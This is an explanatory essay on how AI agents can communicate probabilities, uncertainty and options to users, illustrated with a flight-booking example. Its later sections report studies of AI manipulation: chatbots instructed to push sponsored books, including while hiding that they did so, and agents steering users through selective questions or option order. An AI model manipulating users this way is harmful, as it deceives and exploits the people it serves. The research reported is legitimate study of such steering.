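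People often misread the number needed to treat, even though it uses whole people and reflects the absolute benefit. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* describes a study in which 80% of participants agreed that a drug was beneficial regardless of how many people had to take it for one to benefit.

For side effects, the most useful figure is often the risk the treatment adds. Benda and colleagues found moderate evidence that people worry less when a risk is described as "3 more people in 100, on top of the 10 who would have this problem anyway" than when it is described as 13 in 100 compared with 10 in 100. People who worry less aren't necessarily better informed, but the first wording makes it explicit that most of the risk would exist without the drug.

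### Keep the bottom number the same

Two risks are easier to compare when they have the same denominator, such as 5 in 100 and 4 in 100. If the same risks are written as 1 in 20 and 1 in 25, the reader has to notice that the larger denominator means a smaller risk.

The 1-in-X format also makes a single risk seem larger. Ancker and colleagues found this effect in 16 comparisons and no effect in six others. Bonner and colleagues describe the effect as small but consistent, and advise against the format because a decision aid should not push people towards one option.

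Percentages and frequencies out of 100 give people similar impressions of a risk in most experiments, although there is some evidence that a frequency seems larger to people who are less comfortable with numbers. Bonner and colleagues suggest percentages for comparing several events, because each risk is then a single figure. For risks below 1%, they suggest frequencies out of 1,000, since some people struggle with figures such as 0.1%. If one risk is 3% and another is 0.2%, an agent can write them as 30 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000.

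Extra decimal places make a number harder to remember. In a large study that Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) cite in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, people recalled a cancer risk best when it was a whole number, and recall worsened with each added decimal place, up to three. "About 8%" is therefore usually more useful than "8.27%", even when the agent has the more precise figure.

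Users also need to know what the number counts. Bonner and colleagues describe a patient whose doctor says the antidepressant fluoxetine carries a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. She might expect problems in at least 30% of her own sexual encounters, but the figure refers to the share of patients affected. "A 30% chance of delay" doesn't specify which flights the agent counted or how late a flight had to be. "Of the last 100 flights on this route, 30 arrived more than an hour late" makes both clear.

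A risk looks bigger over ten years than over one, so an agent comparing two options should state both risks over the same period. Otherwise, a phone with a 3% chance of breaking each year could look safer than one with a 6% chance of breaking over three years, even though the first phone is more likely to break.

### Ninety-two people who flew

An agent can state the same probability as the chance that something will happen or the chance that it won't. In all 11 comparisons that Ancker and colleagues reviewed on positive events, such as a vaccine working, people thought success more likely when they read the chance of success than when they read the chance of failure. The results for negative events were less consistent. In four of eight comparisons, people thought a bad outcome more likely when they read the chance of it happening, and the other four showed no effect.

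Framing can also change what people choose. Trevena and colleagues say that people often play safe when options are described as gains, and often take a risk when they are described as losses. For the Melbourne traveller, an agent could describe Flight C as a way to keep $1,250 safe, or as a certain loss of $60 to avoid a larger loss that will probably never happen. If the usual pattern holds, the first description would favour the refundable ticket and the second the nonrefundable one.

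The simplest remedy is to give both the chance that an outcome happens and the chance that it doesn't. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* reports that the IPDAS checklist includes showing both the positive and the negative frame, such as survival and death rates. An agent can do this in one sentence: "Out of 100 travellers, 8 cancel and 92 fly."

Anecdotes are harder to balance. Three experiments in Ancker and colleagues' review found that stories about people who had suffered a side effect made the side effect seem more likely, even though readers were also given its probability. A shopping agent faces the same problem when it summarises reviews. If 2 buyers in 100 returned a suitcase because the handle broke, a long quote from one of them could easily influence the user more than the fact that the other 98 kept it.

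### A hundred small figures

An icon array is a grid of figures, often 100, in which the affected ones are coloured. Its main advantage is that it also shows the unaffected people. If an agent draws only the five people who die without treatment next to the four who die with it, the treatment appears to save one person in five. If the agent also draws the 95 and 96 survivors, the reader can see that the groups differ by one person in 100.

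Trevena and colleagues report that pictures showing only the people affected by a risk can reduce understanding of how large the risk is, but tend to make people more willing to take a preventive drug or pay for an improved product. A seller might therefore prefer these pictures to ones that also show the people unaffected.

The evidence for showing the whole group is strong by the reviewers' standards, although not every study agreed. In Ancker and colleagues' review, five comparisons found that a single risk looked smaller when the picture showed the whole group, and five found no difference. The experiments on differences between two risks all found effects in the same direction.

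Adding an icon array (a grid of 100 figures with 5 coloured) to "5 in 100" can help people understand the number and make them less likely to ignore the denominator or be swayed by an anecdote. It doesn't change how large the risk seems. Trevena and colleagues describe the effects of graphics as small to moderate, and they recommend grouping the coloured figures together instead of scattering them. People tend to prefer bar charts to icon arrays, even though a risk looks larger in a bar chart, so their preference isn't a reliable guide to which graphic informs them better.

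An agent could also use an animated or interactive graphic, such as a wheel the user spins to see what might happen. Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, found that only 24 of 181 studies of risk graphics had tested one. These graphics included wheels, slide shows of affected and unaffected people, and icons that moved around the grid to show randomness. There was no strong evidence that they improved understanding, perception or behaviour compared with a still picture.

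Some animated and interactive graphics made things worse. In one study, people did worse with moving icons than with still ones, and preferred the still ones. In another, people who drew a graph of the risks themselves were less able to pick the better treatment. Ancker and colleagues suggest that movement may distract people from judging the size of the number. Most of the 24 studies tested fairly simple designs, so a better design might still work, but an agent has no good reason to add animation by default.

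### Fifteen in 100, but it feels like 41

People may not believe a number applies to them, even when it is presented clearly. Strueder, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Motivated Interpretations of Survival Rates in Icon Arrays*, asked 399 women in the United States to imagine going into labour after 22 weeks of pregnancy. An icon array showed that either 15 or 45 in 100 babies born this early survive with intensive care. The alternative would keep the baby comfortable but offered no chance of survival.

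Some women then reported how many babies out of 100 would survive, and 99% answered correctly, compared with 92% of those who converted the figure into their own baby's chance. All the women then marked their gut feeling about their baby's chance on a scale without numbers. Among those who had reported the figure for babies in general, the average mark was 41% when the array showed 15 in 100, and 56% when it showed 45 in 100. Converting the figure into a personal chance did not reduce this optimism.

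The scale doesn't explain the result, because the women gave significantly lower answers when they used the same kind of scale for the chance of drawing a blue marble from a jar of marbles in the same proportions. Nearly half said they would be more optimistic than the doctor's numbers, so many knew they were departing from the figure.

Women whose gut estimates were above the median chose intensive care 91% of the time, compared with 41% for the others. But whether the array showed 15 or 45 survivors made no detectable difference to the choice. It isn't clear whether the estimates influenced the choices, because wanting to save the baby could both raise a woman's estimate and lead her to choose intensive care. A mother who chooses it because she thinks a 15% chance is worth taking also has an informed preference, but a correct answer to "how many babies survive?" doesn't show whether that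 was her reason.

People can distort risks in favour of an option they already like better. In *Predecisional Distortion of Risk Information Seen in Icon Arrays*, Strueder and colleagues (2026) gave people information that led them to favour one of two treatments before they saw the risks. People judged a 6% risk of death to be more clearly worse than a 3% risk when the treatment they liked less had the 6% risk. Adding icon arrays did not significantly reduce this effect.

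This suggests that an agent should mention the refund terms before the traveller becomes attached to a particular flight. The experiments didn't test whether that would help, but it takes no extra effort.

### Is 8% a lot?

Many people can read "8%" and still not know whether to worry about it. Bonner and colleagues report that about 19% of adults across 23 countries are at or below the lowest level of an international numeracy scale, and can do little more than count, sort and do basic arithmetic. An agent should do the calculations for them, including the difference between two options.

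Labels such as "high risk" or "good value" can help people, especially those who find numbers hard. In one study that Bonner and colleagues describe, people made more use of figures on the quality of care when the figures came with words such as "poor" or "excellent". But labels can also influence people too much. Calling a test result "abnormal" changed people's perceptions and intentions more than the number did.

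Comparisons with other people have a similar drawback. In another study, people told that their risk of breast cancer was above average were more inclined to choose a treatment that reduced it than people told that the same risk was below average. The effects of adding an average were inconsistent across the 15 findings that Ancker and colleagues reviewed.

For a purchase, an agent can often explain a probability by giving the result in money or time, without judging how serious the risk is. If the agent says there is an 8% chance of losing $1,190, the traveller can decide whether that is serious. With a label like "high risk", the traveller has to rely on someone else's judgement, possibly that of a company that earns a fee on the sale.

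### A ticket and a fund

Suppose records show that travellers cancel 8 in 100 trips like the one from Melbourne. An agent would describe Flight B poorly if it said, "Cancellations are uncommon, and 92% of travellers fly as planned. You'll save $60." The message is true, but "uncommon" is vague, the percentage counts only the travellers who fly, and the message leaves out how much the traveller could lose.

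The agent would do better to write, "Out of 100 trips like this, travellers cancel about 8 and take the other 92. If you cancel Flight B, you lose all $1,190. Flight C costs $1,250 and has four more hours of waiting, but you get a full refund if you cancel."

If the traveller wants help with the arithmetic, the agent can add that over many such trips, B would cost $1,190 each time and C would cost $1,150 on average (0.92 × $1,250). The traveller can then weigh the refundable ticket's average saving of $40 against four hours in an airport. The agent should also ask whether anything makes this trip different from the others. Someone with a sick parent or an unfinished visa application may have a much higher chance of cancelling than 8 in 100, and may not want to think about that possibility.

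For investments, an agent should count the years in which a fund lost money. Suppose a user has $10,000 to invest for a year, and the agent is comparing two funds with 50 years of records. Fund X lost money in 10 of those years and Fund Y in 5. A poor message would be, "Fund Y halves your risk of losing money, and big losses are rare." It gives a relative reduction without the starting risk, uses the vague word "rare," and leaves out what the user gives up for the extra safety.

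With invented figures for the gains and losses, a better message would be: "In the past 50 years, Fund X lost money in 10 and made money in 40. Fund Y lost money in 5 and made money in 45. A $10,000 investment would have fallen to $6,500 in X's worst year and to $8,500 in Y's. In an average year, it would have gained $700 in X and $400 in Y."

For Fund X, the agent should count years rather than people. "Of 100 investors in Fund X, 20 lose money" would suggest that investors' results are independent, when everyone who holds the fund for the same year gains or loses together. An accurate picture would show 50 squares, one for each year, with the 10 losing years coloured.

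## How should an agent say what it does not know?

An agent that tells the Melbourne traveller "out of 100 trips like this, travellers cancel about 8" has stated the risk clearly. But the figure might come from a handful of bookings, or the agent might have misread the records. A user may need to hear about any of three kinds of uncertainty:

- Chance: "Out of 100 trips like this, travellers cancel about 8."
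- Weak evidence: "That figure comes from only 50 bookings, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3 to 19 in 100."
- The AI's own mistakes: "I took the refund terms from a travel site and may have matched them to the wrong fare."

The user can respond differently to each kind of uncertainty. Nobody can find out today whether the traveller will fall ill next month, so the traveller has to decide whether to take the risk. More bookings would narrow the range of 3 to 19, if the agent can get them. Anyone can check the refund terms in a minute on the airline's page. If the agent says only "I can't be certain", the user can't tell which kind of uncertainty it means or what to do next.

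Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, call uncertainty from chance "aleatory" and uncertainty from weak evidence "epistemic" uncertainty or ambiguity. Strictly speaking, an agent's mistakes are also a gap in knowledge, but they concern the adviser more than the evidence, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

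### An urn with an unknown mix

People tend to dislike weak evidence more than they dislike chance, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. In a thought experiment made famous by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather draw from the first urn when the prize is for a red ball, and also when it is for a black ball. The second urn can't contain fewer balls of both colors than the first, so these people are avoiding unknown odds, whether or not the odds are worse.

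According to Trevena and colleagues, many experiments have found that ambiguity makes people avoid deciding, expect worse outcomes and worry more, although most of the decisions were hypothetical. Adding a confidence interval to a health risk estimate made people worry more, but they thought the risk was about as large as before.

Suppose a user is choosing between a new hotel with 12 reviews and an older one with 2,000, and both have the same average rating. Someone for whom a bad stay would be a serious problem may reasonably avoid the new hotel because there is less evidence about it. The agent should give the number of reviews for both hotels, because warning about only one would suggest that it had vetted the other.

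### "It could be somewhat higher or lower"

A company might worry that users will stop trusting an agent that admits its evidence is weak. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is the best test of this, with four online experiments on 4,249 people and another on 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

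Across the four online experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people behind the number, while the sentence reduced it slightly. The sentence also made the number seem about twice as uncertain as the range did, perhaps because the sentence doesn't limit how wrong the estimate could be.

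Adding only "estimated" or "around" to a number didn't make people think it was any less certain. In the third experiment, a range printed next to the best estimate caused no detectable loss of trust in the number, but a range on its own or "±99,000" reduced trust. BBC readers who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" found the unemployment rate slightly less certain but trusted it just as much.

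Van der Bles and colleagues point out that some loss of trust is appropriate, since people should rely less on an uncertain number. The second experiment showed a more serious problem. People noticed that there was a range, but halving or doubling its width made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. Few readers would know whether a spread of 142,000 unemployed people is large.

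An agent can help by working out how the range affects the user's choice. If the chance of cancelling is above about 5% (60 ÷ 1,250), the refundable Flight C ($1,250) is cheaper on average than the nonrefundable Flight B ($1,190), leaving aside C's longer wait. If the true rate is 3%, C costs about $20 more on average, but if it is 19%, C saves about $180. The traveller needs to hear about this range because either ticket could be the better deal. A range of 7% to 9% would matter much less, because C would save money on average at either end.

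Other research on ranges is mixed. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that across several studies, 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. The review also describes small focus groups about breast screening, in which a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information, though women with more education generally wanted to see it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people who saw a range for predicted COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

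Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues report that both the IPDAS papers and the Making Numbers Meaningful review conclude that this subject needs more research. For now, the safest format is a best estimate with a range next to it, though these studies measured trust and worry more than what people chose.

### Right 72 times in 100

To warn users about its own mistakes, an agent needs some idea of when it is likely to make them. An AI model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that 80% of the statements it makes with 80% confidence are true. Suppose an agent gives its confidence in 100 statements about fares, and someone checks them all:

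| Agent's confidence | Statements | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

A common measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap, weighted by the number of statements:

(20 × 5 + 30 × 10 + 50 × 15) ÷ 100 = 11.5 percentage points

This agent is overconfident, especially when it is most confident. It could reduce its calibration error to zero by saying "72%" about every statement, since 72 of the 100 are true, but then the user couldn't tell which 28 to doubt.

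Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, or how well confidence separates true statements from false ones. The usual score, called AUC or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The agent in the table scores about 0.62, counting ties as half, while an agent that always said "72%" would score 0.5.

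*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that scores on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, which is too low for a model to just keep quiet when it is unsure. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reduce its errors to 5%. An agent that kept quiet whenever it was unsure would leave out a lot of correct information about flights, so it will often have to tell the user a doubtful fact and say that it is doubtful.

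*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that poor calibration is a particular problem in agents, because they must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence, check a result or ask for help. An overconfident agent may never look up the refund terms, because it wrongly believes it knows them.

### How often do models guess?

Leading models differ greatly in whether they admit that they don't know something. The benchmarking firm behind *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis, tests this with questions about business, law, health, software and other subjects. There are 3,000 of them, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

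wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The firm ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models at maximum effort and the Google models at high effort.

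| Model | Rate | Published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |

These figures are wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. A model that answered 90 questions in 100 correctly and guessed wrongly on the other 10 would therefore have a rate of 100%. The published scores imply that Claude Opus 5.5 got about 65 questions in 100 right and 17 wrong, while Gemini 4 Argon got 48 right and 2 wrong.

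Argon's pattern may be more useful for an agent that can look things up. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) suggests that models which know less but rarely guess may suit work with external tools, because they can tell when to use one. But the test measures what models can recall, so it doesn't show how often an agent would misreport refund terms from a page it had just read.

Rates can also change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that the rate on an earlier version of the test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

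The choice of test matters even more, because GPT-6 Astra can have a hallucination rate of 2% or 50%, depending on the questions and on what the tester divides by. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a rate of 4.2% in its launch post, then changed it to 2% later that day.

### Can users tell when a model is unsure?

Even if a model's internal confidence predicts its mistakes well, users usually see only its words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that each answer they read from an AI model was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on specialist subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence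 varied widely, and the models got between 50% and 63% right.

Participants reading the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with AUC scores of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which participants never saw, distinguished them better, with scores of 0.75 to 0.78. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

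In a second set of experiments, 179 of the participants read answers that said "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. They trusted answers less when the wording was less certain, as they should have. But they also trusted longer answers more, although the extra text didn't help them spot mistakes. An agent that adds a long explanation to a doubtful claim could therefore make the claim more convincing without making it easier to judge.

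Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since no participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. All three models are now old.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people learn which answers to doubt, but it didn't help them answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Most lacked the knowledge to correct the model, and they had no way to find better answers. When they did change the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A traveller who doubts what the agent says about refunds, by contrast, can check the airline's published terms.

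In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers included a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. An impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

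### Should an agent hedge every time?

These results support using hedges to keep people from relying too much on an AI's answers. But users may learn to ignore a hedge that appears in every message. If the agent in the calibration table began all 100 statements with "I may be wrong", it would attach the same warning to 72 true statements and 28 false ones. A user who checked the first few and found them correct would have good reason to stop checking.

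The argument for hedging is strongest when hedges match the model's confidence, and the worry about constant hedging is about hedges that don't. So an agent should hedge only when it has a particular reason for doubt. We can't tell from the experiments how quickly users would start to ignore constant warnings, because Steyvers and colleagues had each participant judge only 40 answers, which someone who talks to an agent every day could see in a week.

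Selective hedging can also mislead users. Once they learn that an agent flags its doubts, they may assume that unflagged statements are reliable. With AUC scores of 0.70 to 0.85, some mistakes will go unflagged. An agent should therefore check the refund terms of an expensive ticket at the source, however confident it is.

An agent could express its doubts in several ways, and the evidence for some is much better than for others:

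| Design | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Range next to the best estimate | "About 8 in 100, and probably between 3 and 19" | The best tested for weak evidence, with little loss of trust in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments |
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure you can change this ticket" | Reduces reliance on the AI, and helps people spot mistakes if it matches the model's confidence |
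| Confidence as a number | "I'm 70% sure you can change this ticket" | Indirect: numbers convey chances better than words, but Steyvers and colleagues didn't show people the models' numbers |
| Named missing fact | "I couldn't find the fee for changing this ticket" | None of these experiments tested it |
| Offer to check | "Shall I check the airline's page before I book?" | None of these experiments tested it |

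Naming the missing fact seems the most promising design for purchases, although it has not been tested for them. The user learns exactly what to look up, whereas Steyvers and colleagues' participants could not look things up. This design also relies less on the model's calibration, because someone can check a log of the pages the agent opened to see whether it reached the airline's terms. An offer to check makes sense if checking takes time or money. If the agent can open a web page in a few seconds, it should do so and report what it finds.

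For the Melbourne flights, the agent might write: "Flight C is fully refundable, according to the airline's page. For Flight B, I found 'nonrefundable' on a travel site, but the airline's page wouldn't load, so I don't know whether you'd get the airport taxes back. You can see the terms under 'fare rules' before you pay."

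## Can the choice of options, or the conversation itself, steer the user?

An agent can state every probability clearly and acknowledge all its uncertainty, yet still influence what the traveller buys. If it finds 41 flights from Melbourne, it has to decide how many to show, which to put first, whether to preselect or recommend one, and whether to word each as a gain or a loss. Even listing all 41 by price makes price more prominent than waiting time. Every arrangement has some influence, but some influence people far more than others.

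### Six jams or twenty-four

Iyengar and Lepper ran the best-known experiment on how the number of options affects purchases, in a Californian supermarket. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* reports that 60% of passers-by stopped at a tasting table with 24 jams, and 40% stopped at one with six. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one. So about 2 in every 100 passers-by bought jam from the larger display, compared with 12 in every 100 from the smaller one.

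Psychologists call this choice overload, and they disagree about how common it is. Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) pooled 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of practically zero (0.02 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12). But in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) used 99 results from 7,202 people and found a significant overall effect once they accounted for the conditions under which people chose. The effect of a large selection depended on how complex the options were, how difficult the decision was, how unsure people were of what they wanted, and whether they intended to buy or only to browse.

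*Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* (Zhang and Xu, 2021) argues that satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak and then falls, and that the peak varies from person to person. An experiment that compares six options with 24 can therefore find harm, benefit or no effect. People who know a product well can consider more options before they reach the peak, while people under time pressure probably reach it with fewer.

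If this is right, no single number of flights is best for every user. A frequent flyer might be happy with fifteen, and someone who has never thought about layovers might do better with three. But one is probably too few. In a 2025 experiment, *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, people who could choose from 4 or 16 mental health exercises were more satisfied with their decision than people offered only one.

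The options the agent leaves off a short list also matter. If it drops Flight C, the refundable one, the traveller never considers whether a refund is worth $60. The agent should therefore explain how it made the list, for example: "These are 3 of 41 flights. I left out anything over $1,300. Do you want to see the rest?"

### If the traveller does nothing

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (0.53 to 0.83), though results varied widely. An effect of that size would raise the share choosing one of two options from 50% to roughly 75%. The researchers' summary in Behavioral Scientist, *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, reports that the studies had 73,675 participants in total.

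*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an experiment on organ donation in which 82% of participants chose to donate when that was the default, 79% when there was no default, and 42% when the default was not to donate. The default to donate therefore hardly changed the outcome, while the default not to donate deterred nearly half of the people who would otherwise have donated. In the same way, preselecting Flight B mainly harms travellers who would otherwise have picked a different flight.

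These averages may be too high. Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that leaves people free to choose any of them. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data and argued that journals had published too many successes and too few failures. After correcting for this, they estimated the average effect at 0.04, though results varied widely, so some nudges may still work well. Also in 2022, DellaVigna and Linos found that nudges in academic journals had increased the behaviour they targeted by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in the complete records of two large American nudge units.

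Defaults probably influence what people choose, but the size of the effect may depend on how quickly they decide. In four experiments and a pooled analysis, *The Limits of Defaults* found a larger effect when people had little time, and a trivial one or none when they had longer. Someone approving a purchase with a fingerprint may spend only a second or two on it, so an agent should leave every option unselected when the purchase is expensive or hard to undo.

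### Top left

The order of options can influence the agent before it influences the user. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a shopping agent choosing between two products picked the first one listed in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of trials when little else distinguished them.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed three models a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four, and shuffled the products' positions. All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. The estimates for GPT-4.1 imply that, with eight identical products, it would choose the top-left one 37% of the time and the bottom-right one 4% of the time. Without position bias, it would choose each one 12.5% of the time. Telling the models to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect. After Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, it switched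 from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. These models are now old, and current ones may have different biases.

A shop could therefore influence the agent's shortlist through the layout of a page that the user never sees. To guard against this, the agent can read the products in several random orders and keep only those it picks every time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* reports that balancing the order removed the bias from its overall estimates.

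### A chatbot that sells books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how far a chatbot can push people towards particular products. The researchers asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495, and randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". One group used a search page, while the others chatted with one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

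Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who reported no bias.

| What the system did | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
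| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, since people choosing at random would have picked one 20% of the time. Active persuasion nearly tripled the share of sponsored picks compared with the search page. The labels and warning lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

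The chatbots praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, but praise did not predict whether people chose one. People chose a sponsored book more often when the chatbot had raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. The chatbots chose their own tactics, so the link between tactics and choices is only a correlation. Still, it suggests that the incomplete descriptions that limited agents in COSHOP could benefit a seller.

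It is less clear that the steering harmed anyone. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots made people genuinely want the books. But most participants in every group took the dollar, even though the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so they can't have cared much which book they got. A traveller who dreads a night in an airport would probably be harder to steer. On the other hand, a real advertiser could match its products to each user, which the researchers did not do.

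Because the researchers instructed the models to promote the books, the experiment shows what a provider could achieve with an instruction that users never see. It doesn't show that Muse or Dots steer people this way. In a survey of 48 people reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% called ads in AI answers unacceptable, and one respondent feared that people wouldn't notice hidden ones.

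An agent can also favour a seller through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this in a simulation with no human participants, so we don't know how strongly people would respond. For example, an agent that earns more from Flight C could ask, "How would you feel about losing $1,190 if your plans changed?" and never mention the extra four hours of waiting. If it earned more from Flight B, it could ask only about layovers. In both cases, the agent would say nothing false and show no advertisement that could be labelled.

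### Helping people think without recommending anything

A chatbot with nothing to sell may also affect what people want. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this with 200 adults in the United States. In each of three rounds, participants read a real dilemma from an online forum, wrote advice for the person facing it and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when the person's partner liked their current one.

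Nobody used AI in the first or third round. In the second round, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and to leave the recommendation to the user. The instructions did not name any values. The other 50 people, the control group, read a fixed text that the same three models had helped to write, and could not reply to it.

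The questionnaire asks people how much they resemble the person in each of a series of short descriptions, from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues grouped the answers into four broad values and subtracted each person's average rating, so that the scores show what matters more or less to that person. They then calculated:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10

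Self-enhancement covers achievement and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. Each multiplier is the number of questions on that value. A score of zero means personal and social values have equal weight.

The effect of each chatbot is the change in its users' average score minus the change in the control group's:

| Chatbot | Effect straight after the chat | In standard deviations |
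|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 points | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 points | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 points | 0.37 |

All three groups moved towards personal focus, mainly because self-enhancement rose. Their concern for others hardly changed in the raw ratings. How much people liked or trusted the chatbot did not predict how far they moved.

By the end of the third round, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. About two-thirds of this narrowing came from the chatbot users moving back, and the rest came from the control group drifting towards personal focus throughout the session.

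The cause is uncertain. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models reflect the individualism of the Western cultures that shaped them. But people who chatted also spent about 3.7 minutes longer on the second round, so the experiment can't separate the chatbot's influence from the effect of thinking for longer. It is also unclear whether the shift was bad for anyone, since some people may give their own interests too little weight.

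We also don't know whether the shift affected any decisions. The researchers did not score which course of action people recommended, although the advice borrowed words and ideas from the chats. Participants were advising strangers, with nothing at stake themselves, and every chatbot had the same instructions. Someone discussing their own job offer might hold firmer views, or might have a longer and more personal conversation that moved them further.

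An earlier experiment also suggests caution about calling a conversation neutral. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 people about US defence spending before and after they talked to a chatbot. On an eight-point scale, support fell by 0.44 points after the chatbot argued for cuts and rose by 0.18 after it argued for increases. Support also fell by 0.25 points when the chatbot was meant to be neutral, but that change was not statistically significant and may be due to chance.

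### When to ask what matters

These results are a problem for any values exercise that an AI runs, because an agent that asks for importance ratings at the end of a long chat may record priorities that the chat has just changed. Even a small change matters when two options are nearly tied, as Flights B and C were.

A test of values congruence could miss such steering completely. If a conversation changes both what people say matters to them and what they choose, the two will still match.

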